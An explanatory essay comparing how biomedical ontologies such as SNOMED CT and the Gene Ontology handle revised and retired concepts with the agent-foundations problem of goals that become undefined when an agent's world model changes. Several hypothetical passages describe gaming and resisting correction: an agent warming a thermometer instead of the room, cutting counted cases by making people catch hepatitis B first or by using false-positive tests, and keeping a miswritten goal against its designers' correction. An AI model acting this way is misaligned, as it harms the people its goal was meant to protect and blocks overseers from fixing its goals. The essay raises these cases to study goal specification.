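# What biomedical ontologies teach about keeping an agent's goals defined as its concepts change

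## What is an ontology, and why can a change in one leave a goal undefined?

In biomedicine, an ontology is a curated, formal list of a field's concepts, such as diseases or gene functions, with their definitions and the relations between them. Hospitals and laboratories tag their data with these concepts so that a computer can find every case of the same thing, whatever words the doctor or biologist used. Curators keep revising the lists as the science changes, but data tagged twenty years ago has to stay usable.

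Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to act on goals, has a related problem. Someone states an agent's goal in terms of one model of the world, but the agent later acquires a better model, which may not include the things the goal mentions. Theorists have mostly studied this in theory, with toy examples, while curators have had to deal with their version every month, with real patients' files at stake. How much of what the curators have learned applies to agents is an open question, and it needs some background from both fields.

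### The parts of an ontology

The mitochondrion is the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. In the Gene Ontology, a widely used list of what genes do and where, this concept has the identifier GO:0005739. The digits carry no meaning, so curators can change the label "mitochondrion" without affecting data that uses the identifier. A written definition, which cites its source, specifies what the concept covers.

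Each concept also has a place in a hierarchy. The basic relation is "is a", meaning "is a subtype of", and a concept may have several parents. In an example from the overview on the Gene Ontology website, *hexose biosynthetic process*, the making of six-carbon sugars such as glucose, is a subtype of both *hexose metabolic process* and *monosaccharide biosynthetic process*. Other relations, such as "part of", connect a step to the larger process it belongs to.

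Many concepts also have a logical definition that software can reason with. *The Gene Ontology Resource* calls these definitions equivalence axioms. They define a concept in terms of other concepts, sometimes from other ontologies. In the sugar example, the axiom would be roughly "a biosynthetic process that produces a hexose". If a chemical ontology lists hexoses as a kind of monosaccharide, the software can infer the second parent. A correction to the chemical ontology can therefore change a biological concept's place in the hierarchy, even if no biologist has edited that concept. SNOMED CT, the large vocabulary for patient records, works in a similar way. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, distinguish the relationships that SNOMED CT's authors state from those that a reasoning program infers.

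Records depend on all of this, since a record typically holds only a concept's identifier, and the meaning has to be looked up in the ontology. In the Gene Ontology, a record links a gene's product to a concept. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a record states that the product has that function, location or role, and that some kind of evidence supports this. By July 2025, curators had drawn over 1.1 million such records from published experiments.

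Queries depend on the ontology even more heavily. A hospital that wants all its patients with epileptic seizures asks for the general concept and everything below it in the hierarchy, rather than listing every type of seizure. Queries can also use attributes. SNOMED CT has more than 120 of them, according to *ECLed*, a paper on a tool for writing such queries. With one, "associated morphology", a researcher can ask for every disorder that involves an infarct (tissue that has died for lack of blood). If an editor moves a disorder to a different parent or corrects an attribute, the same query returns different patients, although nobody has edited the query or the patients' files. The same can happen to biologists, who routinely take a few hundred genes that became more active in an experiment and ask which functions turn up among them more often than chance would predict. Because the answer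 can change with the ontology, Aleksander and colleagues ask users to cite the exact release they worked with.

### Who keeps the main ontologies, and how large they are

The Gene Ontology began in the late 1990s, when the people running databases of fly, mouse and yeast genes wanted to look up genes that do the same job in different species. A consortium of such databases maintains it. According to Gene Ontology's notice *Important* (2026), it had 38,263 concepts in June 2026, and 14.7 million records used them. It has been shrinking. Aleksander and colleagues report that over about three years its editors added 768 concepts and withdrew 4,173, many of them redundant or inconsistent with a stricter idea of what a biological process is.

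SNOMED CT covers clinical medicine in general, including diagnoses, procedures and anatomy. *Forty years of SNOMED* (Cornet and de Keizer, 2008) traces it from a 1965 vocabulary for pathologists to its current form, which dates from 2002. The December 2025 edition had over 378,000 concepts, and Lee and colleagues say SNOMED CT is used in more than 80 countries. Nine countries founded its owner, SNOMED International, in 2007, and the organization now has 54 members, according to its *Members* page. SNOMED CT is revised often. The US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition*, lists a new edition for every month of 2026 through November.

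Mondo merges many lists of diseases into one ontology. It was created because the lists overlap and sometimes conflict, and the tables that translate between them are often incomplete or imprecise. Mondo marks which entries in the other lists are exact equivalents and which are only close. Monarch Initiative's *Mondo Disease Ontology* page reports 29,315 diseases, of which 23,214 affect humans. Mondo began as a research tool, but since February 2026 some hospitals that use Epic, a major brand of patient-record software, have been able to record diagnoses in familiar wording that are linked to Mondo identifiers (OBO Foundry, 2026).

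The International Classification of Diseases, or ICD, is the World Health Organization's system for counting illness and death. Its eleventh revision took effect in January 2022. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that it has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories and that 132 countries are at some stage of adopting it. Because every case needs a place, the ICD relies on residual concepts, such as "other", "unspecified", and "not elsewhere classified", which cover whatever the neighboring categories leave out.

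The OBO Foundry is a community that sets common rules for ontologies in biology and medicine. The Gene Ontology and Mondo both belong to it. Its *Principles* require, among other things, open access, permanent identifiers and properly archived versions. OBO Foundry (2025) reported that over 140 of its ontologies use its shared list of relations.

### A goal written in an agent's world model

An agent, in the theory, is anything that acts in order to achieve a goal. It chooses its actions with the help of a world model, which consists of the states the world could be in and rules for how likely each state is to follow from each action. A utility function *U* gives every state a number, higher for better. For each action *a* open to it, the agent computes the expected utility

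EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · *U*(*s*),

where the sum runs over all states *s* in the model and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of ending up in *s* after doing *a*. It then takes the action with the highest result. The detail that matters here is that *U* accepts only the states of this one model as input.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a short paper by de Blanc (2011), is the usual starting point for what happens when the model changes. De Blanc uses "ontology" for the agent's world model, so an agent is in an "ontological crisis" when its goal is not well defined in its new world model. The agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis, because the formula above has no values of *U* to add up.

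His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how the atoms move, so *U* takes a state, which is in effect a list of atoms with their positions and speeds, calculates the region's temperature and returns a high number if it is right. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined or fundamental objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. *U* can't give the new states any rating, even a low one, because they are the wrong kind of input.

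Quantum physics has a perfectly good notion of temperature, and a physicist who knows what people wanted from the old notion can identify the quantum quantity that serves the same purpose. *U* contains none of that knowledge, and sometimes there may be no such quantity to find. The wiki entry on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this theory first appeared, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that came from the old view of life may make no sense in the new one, and the person has to rebuild them.

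An agent whose world model never changed would avoid this problem, but de Blanc points out that it wouldn't be very powerful. Programmers also can't always wait to write the goal until the agent has learned its final model. They must understand the model's states to assign utilities by hand, and they may not understand a model that a machine has learned from experience. The natural plan, which is to write the goal in a model that people understand and then let the agent upgrade the model, leads to a crisis.

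One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over percepts, the raw inputs that reach the agent. The set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms, so a utility function over those sequences always stays defined. AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, takes this approach and tries to maximize the numbers that arrive on a reward channel.

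De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. He would rather put what they care about directly into the utility function than leave it in an outside system that the agent may try to manipulate. In the temperature case, an agent whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could leave the room cold and warm the thermometer. Its goal would stay defined however its physics changed, but its builders wanted a warm room. De Blanc proposes a method for translating the old utility function into the new model.

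### A goal as a stored query

Stored queries and decision rules have a similar weakness, because they are built from concepts that somebody may later revise and must still give answers afterwards. Neither de Blanc nor the curators seem to draw this comparison, so it is an inference and could fail in some cases.

In July 2026 SNOMED CT retired eleven concepts of the form "awaiting" some procedure, on the grounds that they describe administrative situations and don't belong in the international edition. The release notes, SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), say there is no historical link, meaning no recorded pointer from the retired concepts to current ones. A country can keep such concepts in its own extension. If it doesn't, a hospital that counts its waiting list with those codes will see its count of new cases fall to zero once staff can no longer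 select them. The query will keep running without an error, so the zero could be mistaken for a real improvement. De Blanc's agent, in a similar situation, can't proceed until it has dealt with its crisis.

The hospital has two advantages over the agent. Its query sorts records that already exist, while a utility function has to rate every state the agent can foresee, including states no one has ever seen. Someone at the hospital also knows what the waiting-list report was for and can rewrite it when the numbers look odd, whereas an agent may have only *U* to go on.

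### Non-A, non-B hepatitis

The diagnosis of non-A, non-B hepatitis illustrates most of these difficulties. By the mid-1970s laboratories could test for two hepatitis viruses, A and B, but many people who developed hepatitis after a blood transfusion had neither. In 1975 Stephen Feinstone and colleagues described 22 such patients in whom they had already ruled out type B, and none showed signs of infection with hepatitis A. Nine had antibody responses to cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can inflame the liver, but these were hard to connect with their illness. The researchers suspected infectious agents that nobody had yet identified. Doctors came to use "non-A, non-B hepatitis" as a residual concept for liver inflammation that looked viral in patients whose tests had ruled out the viruses they could test for.

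In 1989 a team led by Michael Houghton at the Californian biotechnology company Chiron identified the hepatitis C virus from a fragment of its genetic material. The same year, George Kuo and colleagues published an antibody test and tried it on patients with the old diagnosis of non-A, non-B hepatitis. They found antibodies to the new virus in about 80% of Italian and Japanese patients with chronic hepatitis after a transfusion, 58% of American patients with no known exposure to blood, and only 15% of patients who recovered after a short illness. These figures are probably too low, especially the last, because antibodies can take months to appear and the first test missed many infections. A few years later, Miriam Alter and colleagues studied 130 American adults with the old diagnosis and found that about four-fifths had hepatitis C.

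Some of the remaining patients had an illness for which no one ever found a cause, and others presumably had liver damage from drugs or an immune disorder that their doctors had failed to rule out. In South Asia, by contrast, contaminated water caused large epidemics, including one in Delhi in 1955–56 with some 29,000 cases of jaundice. Later tests on stored blood ruled out hepatitis A and B. The cause of such epidemics was another virus, now called hepatitis E, which researchers cloned in 1990. The old diagnosis therefore covered a different mix of diseases in different places. It most likely means hepatitis C in a 1985 record from an Italian transfusion ward, but hepatitis E in the file of a patient from an Indian water-borne outbreak.

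Suppose a health service wrote a rule in 1985 to call in everyone with non-A, non-B hepatitis for regular liver checks. After 1989, a rule that looks only for "hepatitis C" misses all the patients whose files still list the old diagnosis, while one that treats every old diagnosis as hepatitis C is wrong for perhaps one American patient in five and for nearly everyone from the Indian outbreaks. For this reason, James Cimino, a specialist in medical vocabularies, later used this diagnosis to argue against relabeling old concepts.

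Suppose an agent has the goal of making new cases of non-A, non-B hepatitis as rare as possible, and is then given the modern list of viruses. If the goal meant only hepatitis C, the agent should screen donated blood, but if it meant hepatitis E as well, the agent should also spend money on clean water. Unlike the temperature goal, this one also has a literal reading that still works, because a patient with hepatitis C has neither A nor B. But the literal reading relies on negative test results, which makes it troublingly close to a goal over percepts. An agent could reduce the number of cases by using a hepatitis B test that gives false positives.

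## What is supposed to stay the same when a concept is revised?

Biomedical curators largely agree that a concept's meaning should stay the same when the concept is revised, and that nearly everything else may change. The standard statement of this view is James Cimino's 1998 paper *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, which lists twelve requirements for such vocabularies. Cimino presented the list as a summary of a decade of other people's research. Lee and colleagues describe it as foundational for clinical vocabularies, and SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a training page for people who write SNOMED CT, still goes through it heading by heading.

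### One meaning, fixed for good

Cimino wants each concept to have exactly one meaning, and no two concepts to share one. He considers "diabetes" alone too vague to have a useful medical meaning, since diabetes mellitus is a disorder of blood sugar and diabetes insipidus is a disorder of water balance. "MI" has too many meanings, since it could stand for myocardial infarction (a heart attack), mitral insufficiency (a leaking heart valve) or medical informatics.

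A concept can be broad as long as one description fits every case. "Myocardial infarction" covers damage to either side of the heart, but it always means a particular disease process at a particular site. Doctors also write "family history of myocardial infarction" and "rule out myocardial infarction". Cimino treats these as different uses of a concept whose meaning stays the same.

From this he derives what he calls concept permanence: "the meaning of a concept, once created, is inviolate." Curators may change a concept's preferred name or mark it as inactive, but someone who reads a twenty-year-old record must still be able to find out what the code meant. For example, if curators need to add a concept for percutaneous pacemakers, whose wires pass through the skin, they may rename the old concept "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker", because in his view that is what it meant all along.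 But they may not rename "non-A, non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", since nobody can infer that a patient who got the old diagnosis in 1980 had hepatitis C. They may not delete the old concept either, even if doctors no longer use it.

Cimino's verdict on the pacemaker case is right only if no hospital ever used the plain "pacemaker" code for an external device. Doctors were pacing hearts from outside the body in the 1950s, before anyone had implanted a pacemaker. If a hospital did use the code for an external one, the new name makes that record false. A curator can't tell from the word or its definition whether this happened.

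Permanence is also why Cimino wants identifiers that carry no meaning, like the Gene Ontology's. Codes that show a concept's place in the hierarchy, with 1280 under 1200 and 1200 under 1000, soon cause problems. A four-digit decimal scheme allows only four levels and ten concepts at each branch. A concept with two parents has no single correct code, and a concept that moves to a new parent needs a different one. Cimino counts changing or reusing codes among the bad reasons for altering a vocabulary. Good reasons include adding concepts, refining them, and removing discovered duplicates.

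SNOMED International also requires a code to keep its meaning. If medical knowledge changes, the organization may withdraw the code and supply a more precisely defined one. It uses the word "code" because it discourages using "concept" for either a code or its meaning.

### What an editor may change

In the Gene Ontology, an identifier belongs to a definition, not to a name. *Guidelines for GO textual definitions* explains this rule with an invented concept called "mouse", which has the identifier GO:0000123 and the definition "a small furry mammal". If the editors rename it *Mus musculus* and keep the definition, the identifier stays. If they decide that "mouse" should mean a piece of computer equipment, they must retire the old concept and give the new one its own identifier, GO:0000456.

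The guidelines call this example trivial, but "a small furry mammal" also fits a hamster. Once the label reads *Mus musculus*, a careful editor will want to tighten the definition, which will exclude any hamster already filed under it. Whether that clarifies the concept or changes its meaning depends on what people have used it for. Under Gene Ontology's practical test, editors should retire a concept only if the new definition would make existing uses incorrect and those uses need correcting. Gene Ontology asks editors to be conservative because each retirement disrupts records, other ontologies and the results of analyses.

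OBO Foundry's *Principle* 19, on the stability of term meaning, requires a definition to always denote the same things in reality. The rule applies to all ontologies that follow OBO Foundry's standards, and OBO Foundry announced its formal approval in 2025. If an edit would substantially change what a definition denotes, the developers must leave the old concept alone and create a new one with its own identifier. "Definition" here covers the written text, the logical axioms, and anything else that fixes the meaning, so the rule still applies when an editor changes only the axioms.

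A concept's referents can include examples that scientists haven't discovered yet. OBO Foundry gives the example of phosphoproteins, which are proteins with a phosphate group attached to at least one amino acid. If a study finds 2,000 more, the concept doesn't need to change, because they were already phosphoproteins. The 1989 discovery about hepatitis was different because doctors had described non-A, non-B hepatitis mainly by what it wasn't, whereas the definition of a phosphoprotein states what a protein needs in order to count as one.

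OBO Foundry lets editors make minor changes for clarity, grammar or punctuation, provided that the referents stay the same. It says that deciding what counts as minor will probably require case-by-case judgment, which it leaves to each ontology's developers, who must take users' feedback into account. It asks only that referents remain stable "within reason", and it sets no limit on how much a concept may change over many small, reasonable edits.

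### Meanings or kinds of thing

None of these rules explains what a meaning is, which ontologists have argued about at length. The philosopher Barry Smith blamed the word "concept". In *From Concepts to Clinical Reality*, Smith (2006) found people using it for a word with a tidied-up meaning, an idea in someone's head, a unit of knowledge and a kind of thing in the world, sometimes all in one paper. An ontology needs to distinguish these senses. It may record that one concept is narrower than another, which makes sense if concepts are meanings. But it may also record that a certain bacterium causes pneumococcal pneumonia, which makes sense only if the concepts are kinds of things in the world.

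Smith wants an ontology to represent kinds, which philosophers call universals. A kind is a pattern that recurs in reality, as a disease does in each patient who has it. His best argument is that doctors can be wrong about whether two terms name different diseases. If agreement determined meaning, any two terms that doctors agreed to treat as different would be different, and there would be nothing further to find out. His counter-example is bilharzia and schistosomiasis, which turned out to be two names for the same disease. Doctors could learn this only by studying the disease, not by examining their ideas or their use of the words.

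Smith found more support in the UMLS, a project of the US National Library of Medicine that links medical vocabularies. One entry in the tenth revision of the ICD read only "parathyroid gland". The UMLS builders linked it to cancer of the parathyroid, not to the gland, because its parent entry concerned malignant tumors of endocrine glands. In other cases they looked for clues to the original authors' thinking in the typesetting tapes of printed books, such as bold type or the number of tabs before a word. Smith says they could tell good clues from bad ones because they knew some medicine and checked the text against the world. When they didn't make that check, they could make mistakes. Early versions of the UMLS, for example, gave one identifier to both aspirin and Aspergum, an aspirin chewing gum.

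Cimino (2006) replied that vocabularies need both concepts and universals, and that the two "can coexist peaceably". He also proposed further requirements about a vocabulary's purpose rather than its structure. Patient records provide considerable support for his position, even if one doesn't share his terms. For example, a doctor may operate because of a "possible tubo-ovarian abscess". There is no kind of abscess called "possible", and Smith lists this entry among those that correspond to nothing in reality. Smith considers it a disguised statement about what somebody knows. That seems right, but medical records are full of such statements, some of them mistaken, and anyone who later wants to know why the surgeon operated has to be able to find them.

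Smith and Ceusters, in *Ontological realism* (2010), offer a way to keep some of these entries. Acts of measurement are a kind, so an editor can define "thing that has been measured", which isn't a kind, as something that was the target of such an act. An editor could presumably define a suspected abscess in the same way, as the subject of an act of diagnosis. Ceusters and Smith, in *A Unified Framework for Biomedical Terminologies and Ontologies*, also allow the older terminologies, which follow how clinicians talk, to stay in use beside the stricter ontologies.

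Gary Merrill accepted many of Smith and Ceusters's criticisms of older vocabularies, but questioned their claim that scientists need realism about kinds to understand and use an ontology. Smith and Ceusters answered that their realism is a method and doesn't depend on whether kinds exist. Someone who rejects kinds can read "instances of Y exist" as "it is appropriate to use the word Y in positive statements about reality" and build the same ontology. In their view, developers should assume that each entry refers to a kind, while knowing that the assumption may fail for any one of them. *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* objects that both camps already believe in a mind-independent world. The advice to base an ontology on data from that world is therefore a truism and can't tell anybody how to build one.

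That criticism seems fair, and the two camps disagree less than the volume of argument suggests. Both should refuse to rename non-A, non-B hepatitis, and for the same reason. Cimino refuses because some of the patients may have had something else, which is a fact about the patients rather than about how anyone uses words. The camps differ more over whether the entry belonged in an ontology at all. Smith and Ceusters hold that there are no negative kinds, and they exclude entries such as "other diabetes" because these describe the state of our knowledge. By that standard, non-A, non-B hepatitis was never a kind of disease. Cimino dislikes catch-all entries too, but he wants to keep any that doctors have already used. A strictly realist ontology would have offered a doctor in 1980 only "hepatitis" and a place for the test results, which would have been less convenient on the ward but would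 have kept the record accurate for longer.

### Names that come before understanding

Smith's account of how diseases get their names bears most directly on goals. Doctors notice patients with an unfamiliar pattern of symptoms and name the disease when they can point to each case but can't yet explain what the cases have in common. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose work Smith cites, had similarly argued that "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry, because people used the word for the liquid in the lakes and rivers around them.

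In Smith's phrase, researchers then have to "solve for this unknown". The cases may turn out to belong to one kind, to several or to none. He writes this as a division of an ontology's entries, *N*, into three groups:

*N* = *N*₁ ∪ *N*₍>₎ ∪ *N*₍<₎

Each entry in *N*₁ corresponds to exactly one kind, each entry in *N*₍>₎ to more than one, and each entry in *N*₍<₎ to none. In these terms, Cimino's demand for one meaning per concept means that every entry must be in *N*₁, which Smith accepts only as a long-term aim. Curators never know exactly which entries belong in which group, because if they did, they would already have repaired the bad ones.

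Smith does propose a way to find suspect entries. Hospitals would give every individual tumor, fracture or infection its own identifier *i*, much as they now do for patients. Each time a doctor applied an entry *p* to it, the system would store a triple ⟨*i*, *p*, *t*⟩, where *t* is the time. An analyst could then collect all the cases filed under *p* and compare their other data. If the cases all resemble one another, *p* probably refers to one kind. If they fall into a few groups, each with its own pattern, *p* covers several kinds, and if no grouping reveals a pattern, *p* may refer to nothing. Smith called the scheme "still highly speculative", and the record systems of the time couldn't support it. The first antibody test for hepatitis C made a similar division in the laboratory, by separating one large group from the rest of the patients with the old diagnosis.

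Smith compares the search for an unknown kind with the search for Pluto, which astronomers had postulated to explain irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Neptune. But Pluto turned out to be far too light to cause them, so although astronomers had found a real object, it was not the one they were looking for. The irregularities disappeared once astronomers had a better figure for Neptune's mass.

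### Four things a goal could depend on

A goal written in 1985 about non-A, non-B hepatitis could depend on the concept's label, its definition, the set of patients already diagnosed, or the referent, which is the disease doctors believed those patients shared. Smith and Ceusters use two sentences about AIDS to illustrate the difference between a set of cases and a kind. In "AIDS is spreading very rapidly through Asia", the word refers to a collection of cases, and in "AIDS is caused by the HIV virus" it refers to the disease itself. They weren't writing about artificial agents, so applying their distinction to goals is an inference.

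In 1985 a programmer had little reason to choose among the four, because they picked out much the same people. After 1989 they no longer did. Suppose the definition was "viral hepatitis in a patient who has neither hepatitis A nor hepatitis B", and the people who wrote the goal worked with transfusion patients, so the disease they had in view was hepatitis C. The table shows which of five patients would count as a case.

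| Patient | By label | By definition | By known patients | By referent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient with hepatitis C | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New patient with hepatitis B and C together | No | No | No | Yes |
| New patient with hepatitis E | No | Yes | No | No |
| Patient from 1982 whose corrected file now reads "drug-induced liver damage" | No | No | Yes | No |
| New patient with an autoimmune liver disease whose doctor still writes the old name | Yes | No | No | No |

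If the agent that is trying to make new cases as rare as possible goes by the label, it has almost nothing left to do, since doctors have largely stopped using the name. It could reach its goal by persuading the last few to stop. If curators had ignored Cimino and renamed the concept "hepatitis C", the same agent would have immediately switched to fighting hepatitis C, which would have been roughly the right thing to do, but only by luck.

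An agent that follows the definition would fight hepatitis C, hepatitis E and any further hepatitis viruses. But the definition excludes anyone with hepatitis B, including patients who also have hepatitis C, so the agent could lower its count of cases by making sure that people who are about to catch hepatitis C catch hepatitis B first.

The set of known patients is a closed list. That suits a health service that only wants to call in everyone who received the diagnosis, including the man from 1982, who may want to know that his file was wrong. But the list doesn't cover new cases unless the agent extends it to people who are similar in some relevant way. The result then depends on whose files the agent started from, since Italian and Indian lists would lead it to different viruses.

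Keeping the referent fixed probably comes closest to what these authors wanted. The agent would treat the old definition as an early, fallible description of a disease and apply its goal to the disease itself once researchers identified it. De Blanc's temperature goal lacks this feature because nothing in its utility function marks the calculation from atoms as a first attempt to describe something else.

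Reference, though, works smoothly only if the cases all belong to one kind. With patients from both Italy and Delhi, the agent has to decide whether to target the most common disease, all of them, or none until somebody clarifies the goal, and the old concept doesn't settle which. Even when the cases are all of one kind, the agent ignores hepatitis E. The people who set the goal might well have wanted to prevent that too, since they were presumably bothered that people were getting sick.

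Curators use all four, each for a different job. People use labels to find a concept and definitions to decide when to apply it. Editors use existing records to see what a change would damage, and the referents are the standard for judging whether the change is allowed. A person decides when these conflict.

### When the definition missed its target

A definition can conflict with its intended referent from the start. The developers had something in mind, but the sentence they wrote describes something else, or a thing that later research shows not to exist. OBO Foundry lists this among the grounds for retiring a concept, even though the developers could correct the sentence without changing what they meant. It gives the same advice about definitions that have become too "damaged" to keep, for instance because they are too vague or because too many people have misunderstood them.

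This is probably because users never had access to what the developers meant. They tagged their data according to the published definition, and silently correcting it would change the meaning of all those records. The UMLS builders could follow the intended meaning of the ICD entry in the parathyroid case because they were only linking to it and did not change the ICD itself.

This reasoning applies poorly to an agent. Thousands of strangers may rely on the exact wording of an ontology, but people who miswrote a goal usually gain nothing when the agent sticks to it. They would want to correct it in place, so someone who remembers the intention must still be able to change the goal. An agent that applied concept permanence to its own goal would resist the correction and preserve the error. Curators also preserve errors, but only for reference. OBO Foundry advises developers to leave the old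 definition in the file when they retire a concept, so anyone with old records can still look up what it covered.

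## What happens when a concept is retired?

When editors retire a concept, they want people to stop using it for new data but still be able to read old data that uses it. In ontologies that follow the OBO Foundry's rules, the concept keeps its identifier and text definition but loses its logical connections to everything else, so reasoning software can do very little with it.

### Taking a concept out of use

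Editors start by checking what still depends on the concept. Gene Ontology's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term* tells them to check whether any gene records use it or the concepts below it, and whether other concepts mention it in their logical definitions. Mondo's *Risky obsoletion check* describes a script that lists the diseases certain outside databases are using, and advises editors to reconsider before retiring any of them.

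OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning* sets out the next steps. Editors mark the concept as deprecated in the ontology's file and put "obsolete" in front of its label. They delete its logical axioms, including those that give its parents. They must also repair every axiom elsewhere that mentions it. Suppose an anatomy ontology records that the nail is part of the fingertip and the fingertip is part of the finger. If editors retire "fingertip" in favor of a better concept, they put the new concept in its place. If they retire it without a replacement, they have to state directly that the nail is part of the finger, or the ontology will lose that fact. An automatic check reports an error if a retired concept still has axioms or another concept's axioms still refer to it.

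The rules are laxer about explanations. Editors should name a successor if there is one, but they don't have to record why they retired the concept. Those who do have used several formats, including free-text comments.

Once editors retire a type of epileptic seizure and delete its links to its parents, a search for epileptic seizures and everything below them will miss the old records of that type, unless someone adds the retired identifier or follows a link to its successor. Editors can also restore a retired concept. Under Gene Ontology's *Restoring an Obsolete Ontology Term*, they remove the obsolete marks and any links to successors, then put the concept back into the hierarchy by hand.

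### Links for programs and links for people

OBO ontologies have two main links from a retired concept to current ones. Cell Ontology's *Keep terms up-to-date*, a guide for users of an ontology of cell types, explains that "replaced_by" names a single concept that a program can safely move old records to. The other link, "consider", lists possible replacements, and a person has to choose among them.

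"Osteoprogenitor cell", for example, has a "replaced_by" link, so a script can update any data that uses it. "Cell by function" has "consider" links to "cell", "native cell" and "cell in vitro". The editors retired it because any cell can be classified by its function, so the concept meant the same as "cell". By that reasoning, they could have used "replaced_by" to send every record to "cell". But a biologist who had used the old concept for cells grown in a dish would then have missed the chance to choose "cell in vitro".

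The choice is harder for the Gene Ontology's "ribosomal chaperone activity", GO:0000005. This concept covered anything that helps ribosomes, the structures in a cell that build proteins, assemble correctly without being part of the finished ribosome. OAK's *Looking up obsoleted entities*, part of the manual for an ontology toolkit, reproduces the retired entry. Editors had filed the concept as a molecular function, which means something a gene product does at the molecular level, such as binding to another molecule. They retired it because it actually referred to a class of gene products and a biological process. A chaperone is a type of protein, and building a ribosome is a long process in which many proteins do different things. The definition described the result the protein helps bring about, but not what the protein does.

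Retiring this concept didn't require any new discovery about ribosomes. The entry lists three possible successors: ribosome biogenesis (GO:0042254), protein folding chaperone (GO:0044183) and unfolded protein binding (GO:0051082). Suppose a biologist had tagged a yeast protein with the old concept because yeast without that protein made too few ribosomes. This supports "ribosome biogenesis", which is a process, but doesn't show that the protein binds to unfolded proteins. If the biologist had instead seen the protein stop other proteins from clumping in a test tube, one of the other two successors, which are functions, would fit better. A curator therefore has to go back to the experiment to choose a successor. A program that compared labels would probably choose "protein folding chaperone" because it shares a word with the old label, whatever the biologist had found.

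### SNOMED CT's reasons for retirement

SNOMED CT's editors must choose a reason when they retire a concept, and the reason limits how many successors the concept can have. The table shows the rules from SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* and the number of concepts that Lee and colleagues list under each reason in the December 2025 edition.

| Reason | Link to successors | Successors allowed | Retired concepts |
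|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Same as | Exactly 1 | 38,888 |
| Ambiguous | Possibly equivalent to | 1 or more | 32,800 |
| Erroneous | Replaced by | Exactly 1 | 2,545 |
| Classification-derived | Replaced by | 0 or 1 | 9,011 (both links) |
| | Partially equivalent to | Any number | |
| Against editorial policy | Replaced by | 0 or 1 | 15,807 (all options) |
| | Alternative | Any number | |
| | None | 0 | |
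| Outdated | Replaced by | 0 or 1 | 9,041 (all options) |
| | Possibly replaced by | Any number | |
| | None | 0 | |
| Meaning unknown | None | 0 | 415 |

Lee and colleagues also list 22,433 concepts that had moved elsewhere, for example to a national edition, and 12,869 of "limited" value, a reason that editors stopped using in 2018. Altogether that makes 143,809 retired concepts. If the 378,000 concepts they report for the whole edition are the active ones, as seems likely, then more than a quarter of the concepts in SNOMED CT's files are retired. The share was about 17% in January 2007, going by the figures in Ceusters, Spackman and Smith, in *Would SNOMED CT benefit from Realism-Based Ontology Evolution?*

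These totals are a poor measure of how fast medicine changes, since duplicates are the largest group. Ceusters and colleagues found 5,402 concepts that had entered SNOMED CT already retired. The editors had wanted to include every code ever issued in the Read codes, an older British system, even those they knew were redundant. Retired concepts also stay in every later release. Ceusters and Bona point out in *Representing SNOMED CT Concept Evolutions using Process Profiles* that this lets a hospital use the current edition to interpret old data.

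Editors retire residual concepts, such as "pneumonia, not elsewhere classified", with the reason "classification-derived". They link each one to its parent, in this case "pneumonia". This is probably the best they can do, but "pneumonia" includes all the cases that the old concept excluded.

SNOMED CT's "replaced by" is also weaker than the OBO link of the same name. The successor of an outdated concept only has to be similar in meaning or more general. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026) describes how editors retired "end-stage renal disease" and replaced it with "chronic kidney disease stage 5". Doctors define stage 5 by how well the kidneys filter blood, but American statistics on end-stage renal disease also count people with a working transplant, whose kidneys may filter much better than stage 5 allows. A program that follows the link could therefore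 misclassify some of these patients.

Small differences like this can build up when editors later retire the successor. Under the rules in SNOMED International's *Outdated Concept*, if B replaces A and C then replaces B, C counts as the replacement for A. The new link doesn't show how much the meaning has changed over the two steps. Another rule can make a link look more certain than it is. Suppose the possible replacements for A are B and C, and a national organization takes over B. The rules then drop B, leaving C as the only candidate, although nobody has found evidence against B.

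### Concepts with no successor

Three of SNOMED CT's reasons for retiring a concept explicitly allow for no successor, and they cover very different situations. Editors choose "meaning unknown" when they can't determine what a concept meant. They normally have to search the clinical literature first, in case the name is an old term for something recognizable. A name with two clear meanings doesn't qualify, since editors can link to both.

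By contrast, the meaning of "ice pick lobotomy" is clear. In this operation, the American neurologist Walter Freeman pushed a pick through the eye socket to cut connections in the patient's brain. SNOMED International's guidance says he last performed it in 1967, and uses it as an example of an outdated concept with no suitable replacement. The rules would have allowed editors to link it to a more general concept, such as "operation on brain". But anyone who then updated the old records would have lost the most important fact in them, namely which operation the patient had.

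The "awaiting" concepts had no successor because they are administrative. SNOMED International retired a first group of twelve in June 2026, before the July release. It did so even though patients still wait for operations and the meaning of the concepts is clear.

A goal can therefore still be meaningful when its concept has no successor. Preventing ice pick lobotomies is a clear goal that has presumably been achieved for decades, and shortening waiting lists is a clear goal that still needs plenty of work. Only "meaning unknown" resembles the situation of de Blanc's agent, whose utility function isn't defined for the states of its new model. This comparison is an inference, since SNOMED International wasn't writing about agents.

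An agent would also need to know whether editors looked for a successor and found none, or just didn't record one. Mondo's *merging and obsoleting* tells editors to leave the "consider" field blank if there is no replacement, so a blank could mean either. On Biostars, a forum for people who analyze biological data, a user of one ontology asked how to infer a replacement for a retired concept that had neither link. SNOMED CT's editors can record "no suitable replacement identified", which is more useful than a blank because it means they looked for one. KGCL's *Obsoletion*, part of a formal language for describing changes to ontologies, has a separate category for retirement with no direct replacement.

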